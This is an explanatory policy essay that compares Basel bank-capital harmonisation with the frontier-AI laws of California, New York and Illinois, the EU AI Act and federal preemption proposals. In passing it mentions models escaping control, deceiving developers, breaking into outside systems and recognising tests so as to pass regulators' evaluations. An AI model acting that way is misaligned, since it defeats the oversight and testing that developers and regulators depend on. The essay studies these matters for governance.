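The rules are called the Basel accords, after the Swiss city where the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision meets. The committee brings together central bankers and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions but has no legal power over them. According to GlobalCapital's *Nationalist bank regulation from the US is the rule, not the exception*, the committee can only grade countries and embarrass them. The major economies and many developing countries have still adopted its standards at least in part.

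### How a risk weight changes what a bank buys

A bank lends out its owners' money, called capital, along with a much larger amount that it has borrowed from depositors and others. If a bank has lent $1,000 and $80 of that is capital, it can lose up to $80 and still repay everyone it borrowed from. A capital requirement sets the minimum amount of capital a bank must have.

Before the crisis, the basic capital requirement was 8% of a bank's assets, but regulators first multiplied the value of each asset by a risk weight, so that safer assets needed less capital. Romano (2019) gives examples in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*. A $1,000 business loan needed $80 of capital and a $1,000 home mortgage needed $40. A highly rated $1,000 mortgage-backed security, which gives its holder a share of the payments on a large pool of mortgages, needed only $16.

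Suppose that each of these assets earns the bank $10 a year after it has paid its lenders:

| $1,000 held as | Risk weight | Capital needed | Yearly profit per $100 of capital | Loss that wipes out the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business loan | 100% | $80 | $12.50 | 8% |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $40 | $25.00 | 4% |
| Highly rated mortgage security | 20% | $16 | $62.50 | 1.6% |

The securities would match business loans even if they earned only $2 a year instead of $10. But a 1.6% fall in their value would ruin a bank that had the minimum capital and held nothing else.

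The low weight on mortgages was reasonable in the 1980s, when only people with good credit could get them. By the mid-2000s lenders were also making "subprime" loans to people with poor credit, expecting that rising house prices would let these borrowers refinance. Rating agencies gave securities built on these loans the same top grades as before, so the capital requirement stayed at $16. From 1998 to 2006 house prices rose and the loans performed as expected, so regulators had little reason to reconsider the requirement.

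### How one mistake spread

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that the accords turned this mistake into a global one. A bad risk weight in one country would have pushed that country's banks towards the wrong assets. But because many countries used similar weights, banks around the world had the same reason to buy American mortgage securities, and they lost money together when American house prices fell. According to *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015), from the Global Network for Advanced Management, Romano suggested in a lecture that with less uniform incentives the crisis might have stayed in the United States.

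Some of the evidence comes from vehicles that banks set up to buy long-term assets, typically mortgage securities, with short-term borrowing. In January 2007 commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of this borrowing in US dollars, and banks from outside the United States accounted for $412 billion of it, or 58%. Romano also points out that banks held more mortgage securities, and concentrated more heavily on them, than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds did. The Basel rules gave those other investors no reason to hold the securities, which they apparently found less attractive than banks did.

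That comparison is suggestive, but banks also differed from the other investors because they created these securities and, as Romano notes, kept them on their books until they could sell them. Some of what banks held when the market collapsed was therefore unsold inventory.

Uniform rules also make mistakes harder to find and correct. If every country uses the same weights, nobody can see how banks would have done under different ones. Any correction needs agreement among many governments, each with banks to protect. Romano's example is the definition of core capital, which includes some doubtful assets that were important to Japanese, American, French and German banks. When the committee tightened the definition after the crisis, it limited these assets but kept them. The same reforms raised capital requirements but left the favourable weight on mortgages in place.

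### Banks would have copied each other anyway

Banks have their own reasons to be alike, and *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* (Goodhart and Wagner, 2012) lists several. A government can let one bank fail but not most of them, so a failing bank is more likely to be rescued if many others fail at the same time. Managers who lose money when everyone else does usually keep their jobs. A bank that becomes more like its rivals raises the risk of a joint collapse but bears only part of the cost.

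Supervisors also make banks more alike when they spread "best practice". If all banks assess risk in the same way, they will all sell at the same moment. Goodhart and Wagner see a similar mechanism in the stock market crash of 1987, when many large investors had adopted strategies of selling after prices fell. Their selling turned a small shock into a fall of about 30%.

Caution by each bank can make the whole system more dangerous. Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of asset. In a given year, each kind independently has an 8% chance of a moderate loss and a 2% chance of a severe one. A bank that holds only one kind fails if that kind suffers either loss. A bank that splits its money equally between them survives one moderate loss but fails if there are two, or if there is a severe one.

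| | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds one kind of asset | 10% | 1% |
| Both banks hold half of each | 4.6% | 4.6% |

When each bank spreads its investments, its own risk falls by more than half, but a joint failure becomes more than four times as likely. An AI regulator who tells every developer to use the best-known mix of safeguards may face the same trade-off.

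Goodhart and Wagner would require more capital from banks whose profits or share prices move most closely with the rest of the sector, and less from the others, so that the average requirement need not change. They would not tell banks what to hold, so each bank could find the cheapest way to differ from the rest. The drawback is that, in the usual paraphrase of Goodhart's own law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A bank might find a product that lowers its measured correlation without making it any safer in a crisis.

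### Too uniform, or too weak?

Many people draw the opposite lesson from 2008, which is that the rules were too lax, countries applied them unevenly, and banks got round them. A lot of evidence supports this view too.

The rules were much less uniform than Romano's argument might suggest. *From Failure to Failure* (Lall, 2012) notes that regulators abandoned Basel II, the second accord, before fully implementing it. The United States was still moving towards it when the crisis began. American regulators had also issued a separate rule that let banks use credit ratings to calculate the capital they needed for these securities, so Basel was not solely to blame.

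Banks also practised regulatory arbitrage, which means moving business to wherever the rules treat it most lightly, or relabelling it so that lighter rules apply. Romano reports that a bank that moved loans into one of the vehicles described above, and guaranteed the vehicle's debts, needed less than a fifth of the capital it would have needed for the loans on its own books. For $1,000 of mortgages, that is less than $8 instead of $40. By June 2007 "shadow banking", the part of the system that did the work of banks outside bank regulation, had gross liabilities of about $22 trillion, against $14 trillion for traditional banks. (The gross figure overstates the difference, because it counts some debts more than once.)

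There is some evidence that stricter national rules helped. Spain's central bank made banks hold the same capital for assets in such vehicles as for assets on their own books, and Spanish banks largely stayed out of that market. Many of them later got into severe trouble through ordinary property loans, a danger this rule did not address. American banks had to meet a leverage ratio, a minimum amount of capital relative to all assets regardless of risk, while European banks mostly did not have to. Romano cites work by the economist Ashoka Mody that found European banks had borrowed more heavily before the crisis.

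The two explanations are hard to separate because the worst loophole was both weak and widespread. The $412 billion that foreign banks sponsored fits either one. Romano's counterfactual, in which countries had different rules and the crisis stayed in America, is also impossible to test, and some of those countries would surely have chosen laxer rules.

More freedom would not necessarily have helped either. The accords set minimums, so American regulators were already free to require more capital for subprime mortgages. They did not, partly because politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes, and partly because many of the lenders were not banks.

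Romano's most useful concession is that some uniform rules do not push banks into the same assets. A 4% leverage ratio requires $40 of capital for $1,000 of any asset, so it gives banks no special reason to buy mortgage securities. Its weakness is that a risky loan needs no more capital than a safe one. Basel III, the accord that followed the crisis, uses a leverage ratio as a backstop to risk weights. The danger seems to come from rules that are uniform and also steer everyone towards the same choice. The evidence supports this narrower claim better than the claim that harmonisation causes crises.

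### Permission to be different

In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, Romano proposes keeping the accords but letting countries depart from them. A country would submit its proposed departure to the other members for review. If they approved it, the country could go ahead while they monitored its effect on systemic risk, the risk that trouble in finance will damage the wider economy. If the departure increased that risk, they would withdraw permission.

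For example, a country might replace risk weights with a leverage ratio and require its banks to issue subordinated debt. Holders of this debt are repaid only after other creditors, so they have good reason to watch for excessive risk-taking. If the country's banks did better than others in the next downturn, other countries could learn from the change. If they did worse, the damage would probably be smaller than if every country had made the change.

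Romano also wants regulators to run experiments in their own countries. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted a restriction on short selling (betting that a share will fall) for a random selection of shares. The harm that company managers had predicted did not appear, and the commission scrapped the restriction in 2007. But the experiment took place in calm conditions and did not settle what to do in a panic. In 2010, after the crisis, the commission brought back a milder version that applies only when a share has already fallen sharply.

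Where experiments at home are impractical, Romano suggests comparing countries. For instance, the United States restricts banks' trading on their own account, while Britain makes large banks separate everyday banking from investment banking.

The weak part of the plan is the monitoring. Romano cites a survey that found ten definitions of systemic risk and 31 ways to measure it, and argues that even the best measure would not stay the best for long. Reviewers would probably struggle to tell whether a departure had increased the risk. If a country had received permission in 1999 to let its banks hold less capital against subprime securities, seven years of monitoring would have found nothing wrong. Any permitted departure therefore needs a limit, set in advance, on how much damage it could do.

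The reviewers could also reject good ideas. They trained in the same economics and wrote the common rule, so they may approve only departures that share its assumptions. Including some reviewers who have publicly criticised the rule would help.

### One body, or many?

A system of reviewed departures needs somebody to do the reviewing. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of treaties and international organisations to ask whether one global body should govern AI or a patchwork of bodies should share the work. They found six considerations:

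| Consideration | Which way it points | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so strong that drafters of environmental treaties avoid trade measures |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain poorer countries, which cannot attend everything |
| Slowness and brittleness | Many bodies | A round of tariff talks took 8 months with 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months with 125 parties from 1986 |
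| Breadth against depth | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries moved intellectual property talks to bodies that suited them, but campaigners also changed forum to get landmines banned |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements did merge into the WTO, after decades |

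Some considerations are less one-sided than they appear in the table. A single body is a convenient target for lobbyists, but when there are several bodies, powerful companies can afford to send people to every meeting, while charities can't. Cihon and colleagues expect an AI treaty to be particularly slow because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and private companies have much of the expertise.

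They conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they want someone to monitor whether the existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps. This is sensible, but they don't say how badly those bodies would have to perform before governments should centralise.

One of their arguments for a patchwork is that it fails only if all its parts fail at once. Basel is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument. Each country had its own regulator and laws, and the committee could not force them to act. The system was formally decentralised, yet many regulators made the same mistake because they had copied the same weights. Romano proposes the reverse, a central body to permit different rules. Governments can therefore choose separately how many institutions to have and how much variety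 to allow in the rules.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson about steering seems to apply well to AI. If a law required models to pass one specific test before release, every developer would adjust its models to pass that test, much as banks bought whatever assets required the least capital. The closest equivalent to a subprime mortgage would be a new kind of model that still scored well, but for reasons that no longer had much to do with safety.

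Other parts of the lesson apply poorly to AI, mainly because banks fail often enough for regulators to study the failures, painful as they are, and compare one set of rules with another. The United States alone lost 465 banks between 2008 and 2012, and Eurofi (2024) cites the more recent collapses of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse as reminders of why strong rules matter. An AI catastrophe might have no earlier cases to learn from and leave no chance to correct the rules afterward.

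Suppose catastrophes happen on average once a century under a common rule and twice a century under a departure from it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% under the rule and 82% under the departure, so ten such years would be almost worthless as evidence. If the departure also raised the number of minor incidents from 10 to 20 a year, one year of records would probably reveal the change. Comparing rules for AI therefore depends on minor incidents being well reported and having the same causes as major ones.

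Banking also differs from AI in how well failures can be contained. Goodhart and Wagner worry only about events that strain a large part of the banking system, not about isolated bank failures, and variety helps protect against such events. Romano's argument therefore applies to AI failures that society could survive, but not to weakest-link problems, in which one lax country can cause a disaster everywhere.

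AI also has no real equivalent of capital. A bank's capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so a regulator can require more of it without knowing what will go wrong next. The closest equivalents in AI are probably measures that limit the damage from many kinds of failure, such as the ability to shut a system down quickly, return to an earlier version, and prevent theft of the weights. These are good candidates for uniform rules because they depend less than most safeguards on a particular theory of how AI will go wrong.

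### A checklist for permitted departures

A regulator could allow a country or a developer to depart from a common AI rule on these conditions:

1. The applicant says which harm the rule is meant to prevent and how the alternative would prevent it. "Our industry needs flexibility" is not an answer.
2. The worst plausible failure is one that people could contain and reverse. If it isn't, the regulator refuses, however good the evidence looks.
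3. The departure starts small, with a limit on the number of systems or users it covers.
4. The applicant and the regulator agree beforehand on several measures of success, including minor incidents, and on the result that would end the experiment.
5. The reviewers include people who would suffer from a failure and gain nothing from a success.
6. The applicant publishes the results even if they are embarrassing, since otherwise nobody else learns from them.
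7. Permission ends on a fixed date unless the reviewers renew it. (An expiry date is less risky here than for most safety rules, because the common rule comes back into force.)
8. The regulator limits how many others may adopt the same departure before the results are in. If everyone switches to it, the field has just replaced one monoculture with another.

The eighth condition is the easiest to forget, because a popular departure looks like a successful one.

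### When departures become a race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, each regulator weakens its rules to attract business or protect its own companies, and the others follow. Banks often describe any difference between countries as a problem. Hessenmüller (2026), in *Competitiveness and resilience*, a Standard Chartered executive's view, complains that divergent versions of Basel III increase banks' operational burden and complicate compliance. That is a real cost, but it would be just as real if every difference made the system safer. The signs of a race are more specific:

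- Nearly all the departures make compliance cheaper. Since nobody needs permission to exceed a minimum, a fair count has to include countries that have chosen to be stricter.
- Regulators justify a change by what their neighbours are doing. European supervisors had warned against postponing Basel III, but the European Commission postponed it anyway, and *EU’s Basel III delay invites all to play for time* predicted the consequence in its title. In January 2025 Britain put its own version off until 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans.
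- Regulators describe large changes as small ones. The Asset's *Basel consensus reforms under pressure by US banks* observes that supervisors are adept at presenting departures from international standards as minor variations.
- Companies move their legal home, or the label on a product, but go on doing the same thing.
- Figures that used to be comparable no longer are. Eurofi warns that uneven implementation could do this to banks' capital ratios, after which a weak bank can look as strong as a sound one.
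- Reviewers never refuse an application or withdraw a permission.

One of these signs alone proves little. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) describes developing countries that have kept the much simpler standards of the 1980s. Some of their regulators doubt they could run the newer system properly, which is a good reason to keep the old one. Some of their politicians want to keep directing who gets credit, which is a worse reason. The two motives can produce identical rules, so a reviewer has to ask what the country would do if the simpler rule turned out to cost its banks more.

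## American and European laws on frontier AI

Bank regulators argue about who may depart from a shared international rule, but the United States has no federal law on frontier AI for states to depart from. Three states have written their own laws, and both OpenAI and the White House have warned of a patchwork in which every state demands something different. All three laws are public, so anyone can check how much they differ.

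### One text in three states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison of the two states' laws by the law firm Cooley, she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

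Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most provisions apply from January 2027, but the requirements for a published safety framework and an outside audit do not apply until 2028. In December 2026, the patchwork consists of one law in force and two that start within weeks.

The table compares the main clauses, using AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

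| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Same | Same |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes, on ten topics | Same ten topics | Same ten topics, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
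| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Same as New York |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |

The laws also share a definition of "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

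The three laws let developers choose their own safeguards, so companies can differ in how they test and protect their models. A large developer writes and publishes its own framework, which it must then follow. It also publishes a report with each new model and, normally every three months, sends the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

The audit and the incident deadline are the differences a developer would notice most. New York has also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can consider further reporting duties, so its law could become less like the other two. For now, the laws are similar enough that professionals can confuse them. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the accounting firm's guide for companies, lists the disclosure statement and fee as requirements of Illinois alone, although New York has both.

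Because the three laws share definitions, they also share gaps. If a company uses a leading model's answers to train a smaller one with 10²⁵ operations, the smaller model falls outside all three laws, however dangerous it is. New York's original bill covered models trained this way. A company with $400 million in revenue would not need a framework in any of the three states, even if its model were very dangerous.

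The definition of a reportable incident leaves a worse gap. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems would probably not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. A developer could therefore obey all three laws without telling the states about the near misses from which they could learn the most.

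All three laws could also fall to one act of Congress or one court ruling, so having three gives little more protection against failure than having one. New York's law might do slightly better in court. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out, it applies only to models developed or operating at least partly in New York, which could help it survive a claim that it interferes with trade between states.

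### How the template spread

California and New York considered stricter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes, notes that California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's original RAISE Act would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly audits, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the ban and the audits and cut the penalties by 90 percent.

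CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and observes that the heaviest proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. But no developer has ever had to comply with New York's ban, so nobody knows whether it would have prevented a reckless release or merely delayed good models. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, report that Hochul did not publicly explain why she moved towards California's text. They think that text probably seemed less vulnerable to industry opposition.

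New York and Illinois also followed California too early to learn much from its law's results. Hochul settled on California's approach in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Illinois legislators passed their version about five months after it did, and California doesn't have to publish its first summary of incidents until January 2027. The text spread because legislatures could pass it, which is a real virtue in a law.

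### What the Illinois audit could teach

Because states have copied each other's laws, Illinois's law is almost the same as those of other states, except that it adds a major requirement. This makes comparing them useful, roughly like an experiment on the effects of that requirement.

From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

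The audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, even if that framework is bad. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every month and does so ten times in a year, while another promises one test a year and runs it. The first gets a report listing two missed tests and the second gets a clean one, although the first ran ten times as many tests. If customers and journalists judge developers by their deviations, developers will learn to promise less. Auditors should therefore publish what each company promised as well as whether it kept its promises.

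The auditor's independence is also weaker than it appears, because the developer chooses the auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the next year. Even the state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

*America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, an article from a start-up advocacy group, argues that without a trusted framework for evaluation, the audits will be inconsistent or even meaningless. This is partly right. An auditor doesn't need a theory of alignment to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but deciding whether the company "substantially complied" takes a lot of judgement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, written when the bill passed, estimated that people had about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

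The bigger obstacle to learning is the lack of a comparison group. When one state raises its minimum wage, economists can compare its workers with those across the border. But the company that Illinois audits also serves California, so there is no unaudited version of OpenAI to serve as a comparison. Comparing a company before and after its first audit won't help much either, because its models will have changed so much in the meantime.

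Illinois could work around this by paying a second auditor to examine some of the same companies without talking to the first. Suppose one auditor finds eight deviations and the other finds six, including four that the first also found, so together they have found ten. If each auditor's chance of finding a deviation doesn't depend on whether the other found it, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4, or 12, which leaves about two undiscovered. If both tend to miss the same things, as AI judges do, the true total is higher. If the two auditors' findings barely overlap, the state knows that one audit is not enough.

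Another test would use lapses that companies have already found. An auditor could receive the records from the 11 months when Anthropic's biological-weapon filters were off for contractors, but not the later disclosure, to see whether the auditor spots the lapse. A few trials like this would show more about how well audits catch lapses than several years of clean reports.

### What OpenAI means by reverse federalism

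In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposes "reverse federalism" on the company's behalf. Under this approach, states pass laws that mirror one another until they add up to a national standard without a vote in Congress. In the usual account of American federalism, by contrast, states try different policies and Congress copies what works. Lehane would still prefer a federal law, and sees the matching state laws as a step towards one.

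Lehane writes as if California, New York and Illinois had aligned on requiring a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Only Illinois requires the audits. He warns states against adding much else, and thinks they should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. He is happy for them to experiment with youth protection, electricity and AI education.

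The proposal would have every state pass the same text, which gives up most of the reason for having several lawmakers, because fifty copies of one law provide no more evidence than one. OpenAI also has an interest in this text, since it already publishes a framework and would have to change relatively little. Still, the company has backed mandatory audits, which the industry had helped to defeat in earlier bills, and the news site Forkast reports that OpenAI has since endorsed further requirements in California. The template may therefore gain more requirements, and if it does, other states may soon join Illinois.

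### One federal rule or several state ones

Some people who want a federal rule have written state rules. Daniel Didech, the lead sponsor of SB 315 in the Illinois House, told NBC News that "the states shouldn't be doing this".

Expertise is probably the best reason to agree with Didech. A state emergency agency that receives a report about an AI system's ability to design a pathogen can't compare the report with classified intelligence. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither California's law nor New York's provides a method for analysing such reports. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work under agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, though a presidential order in June 2026 left such access voluntary.

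There is also a democratic objection to state laws. A large developer will usually find it easier to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere than to vary its safety practices by state. Illinois can therefore set rules for a company whose customers mostly live in other states and have no vote in Illinois.

The same fact supports the case for state action. A state with no AI law does little harm as long as another state's law covers the same companies, so one good law is enough. But a single bad law could also make every large developer waste money on the wrong precaution.

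CSIS argues that state laws should inform a federal law rather than be treated as an obstacle to it. So far, Congress has mainly learned from the state laws what legislatures will accept. The first incident summaries and audits could start to provide evidence about what works, which is a reason not to override the laws just before those reports arrive.

Much of the dispute is supposedly about the expense of complying with many laws, but the main participants offer few numbers. Lehane, for OpenAI, which has an interest in the outcome, warns that a patchwork of laws would divert resources from safety, especially at start-ups, but gives no estimate. Phillips-Robins and Singer, at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, conclude that developers don't yet face the substantial extra burden that supporters of preemption expected. They compared the texts of the laws but didn't measure compliance costs,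 which would require companies' accounts.

Lehane's concern for start-ups is a weak objection to these three laws, because they exempt companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the framework and the audit. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents. KPMG expects the number of companies above the thresholds to rise quickly by 2030, but only a few are above them now.

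As an invented example, suppose a developer spends $3 million a year complying with its first state law and $200,000 on each further law that is nearly the same. Fifty such laws would cost it $12.8 million a year, while fifty unrelated laws at $3 million each would cost $150 million. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, those totals are 0.13% and 1.5% of revenue. For one just above the $500 million threshold, they are about 2.6% and 30%. In this example, the similarity of the laws matters much more than their number. A proper estimate would therefore need to measure the cost of complying with each additional law, and a state could do this by asking developers to report what they spend on each extra filing.

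### A federal minimum or a federal ceiling

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law in very different ways. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadline only if the federal law allowed stricter state rules. Congress could also suspend state laws without replacing them.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a federal law will fail to cover a serious danger, and that each of three states has a 30% chance of covering it. Under a federal ceiling, the chance that no law covers the danger stays at 20%. Under a federal minimum, it falls to about 7% if the states legislate independently, since all three would also have to miss it. If the states copy one another, it falls only to 14%. A federal minimum is therefore worth more when states legislate independently.

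But a minimum also leaves each state free to make a mistake that spreads to the whole industry. A sensible compromise would be for Congress to fix the definitions, the forms and the place where companies send reports, and bar states from adding their own paperwork, so that nobody has to file the same thing three times. Congress could also set minimum precautions and let states require stronger ones.

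Under their existing laws, California and New York can let a developer satisfy state incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Illinois has a broader clause that could let developers satisfy its whole act this way, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. A federal rule without that requirement would leave the Illinois law in force unless Congress overrode it.

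The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on them. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the authority to override state AI laws, so only Congress is likely to do so. They also note that a leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published version did not mention it.

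The most ambitious attempt was the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group criticised it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

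An expiry date on preemption has some appeal because power returns to the states if Congress does nothing. But a freeze from early 2027 to early 2030 would probably have stopped the Illinois audits before they started. Federal audits would have replaced them and taken place twice as often, but there would have been nothing to compare them to.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the earlier draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's duties would vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The sponsors want uniform national standards that avoid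 a patchwork, so the bill seems more likely to cap what states can require than to set a minimum.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it under Democratic majorities in both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect that the midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. For now, a frontier developer in the United States has to comply with California's law and prepare for two more.

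### Whether Europe offers a real alternative

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, differs more from the American laws than they do from each other. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and regulators can add smaller models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore covered in Europe but in none of the three states. The Act also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in sales, 3% is $300 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

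The details are in a code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, which includes a chapter on safety and security for the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The political scientist Ben Crum has asked whether the AI Act exports one model of regulation to the rest of the world or invites experiment. People who expect it to export a model usually have in mind the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt a European rule everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several. On the second view, the Act sets broad aims and lets people try different ways of meeting them, and the rules are then revised based on what they learn.

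The code will become the only practical way to comply if nearly every developer signs it and regulators treat the rest with suspicion. But if regulators publish how non-signers met the same duties, and accept the methods that worked, the rest of the industry can learn from them. This would be close to Romano's proposal to let banks depart from the standard rules, with regulators reviewing the departures.

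American laws may not have taken their safety framework requirements from the EU. CSIS found four requirements in all the policies it compared: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks, and measures to reduce them. It attributes this consensus to governments and companies influencing each other. Anthropic's first framework predates the AI Act and all three American laws, so American and European legislators have largely made an industry practice compulsory.

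The European alternative's lower threshold would cover some dangerous models that the American laws miss, but the protection it adds is limited because both systems rely heavily on developers' own tests. A model that recognises when it is being tested could therefore satisfy regulators in both Brussels and Sacramento.

The EU has also revised its rules for "high-risk" AI systems without any experience of how they worked. The Act's duties for these systems, which include those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and in 2026 the EU agreed to a deferral. There was a practical case for waiting, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. But companies that had prepared on time spent money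 on compliance earlier than they needed to. The deferral doesn't affect the separate duties for general-purpose models.

### A shared minimum between countries

American and European laws can reach any company that wants to sell in those markets. They do much less about a developer elsewhere that publishes a dangerous model's weights, so countries need common minimum rules to deal with that case.

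On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

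The subjects suit a common minimum, but they are so vague that a government could sign without doing anything. "Independent checks" could mean Illinois's yearly audit or a voluntary test. One way to judge the final text will be to ask which developers, in which countries, it would require to change something.

Britain has slightly weakened its position by indicating that international principles should come before its own AI law. It could more easily persuade others to accept independent checks if British law already required them. Lehane describes a rival route, in which a US federal law would become the foundation of an American-led international framework. Both routes could lead to similar requirements, but governments outside the American alliance may find a G20 text easier to accept.

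### Making the differences informative

Lawmakers can learn from differences between laws if they change one thing at a time and measure the rest in the same way. For example, when the same incident has to be reported to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, officials can compare the two reports. If the later report regularly corrects the earlier one, officials should treat first reports as an alarm and wait before drawing conclusions. If the two are identical, California's longer deadline serves no purpose.

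The states' current reporting plans would make it hard to count incidents across states. California, New York and Illinois will publish separate, anonymised summaries, starting in January of 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively. If developers report the same four incidents to all three states, readers could easily count twelve, because the summaries won't show which incidents are the same. A shared reference number for each incident would fix this without revealing the company's name.

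Lawmakers who add a requirement should also write down its purpose and what result would justify dropping it. For the Illinois audit, the test might be whether auditors find serious deviations that the company's own staff had missed. California's legislature could commit now to considering an audit rule once Illinois has two years of results. Otherwise legislators will probably side with whoever lobbies hardest, whatever the audits find.

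Differences between laws only create confusion when nobody can explain their purpose. Disclosure statements are renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and it is hard to see what either state could learn from this. It is also a bad sign if companies hire more people to track filings while their safety teams stay the same size, or if two states use the same word for different events and then compare their totals.

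Copying is harder to recognise, because agreement between states looks like confirmation that a clause works. One sign of copying is that a state adopted a clause before anyone had seen it work. Another is a gap that appears in every version, such as the requirement that a theft of model weights must cause an injury before it counts as an incident. If a fourth state passes the same text in 2027 with that requirement unchanged, its legislators probably paid more attention to the other laws than to recent events.
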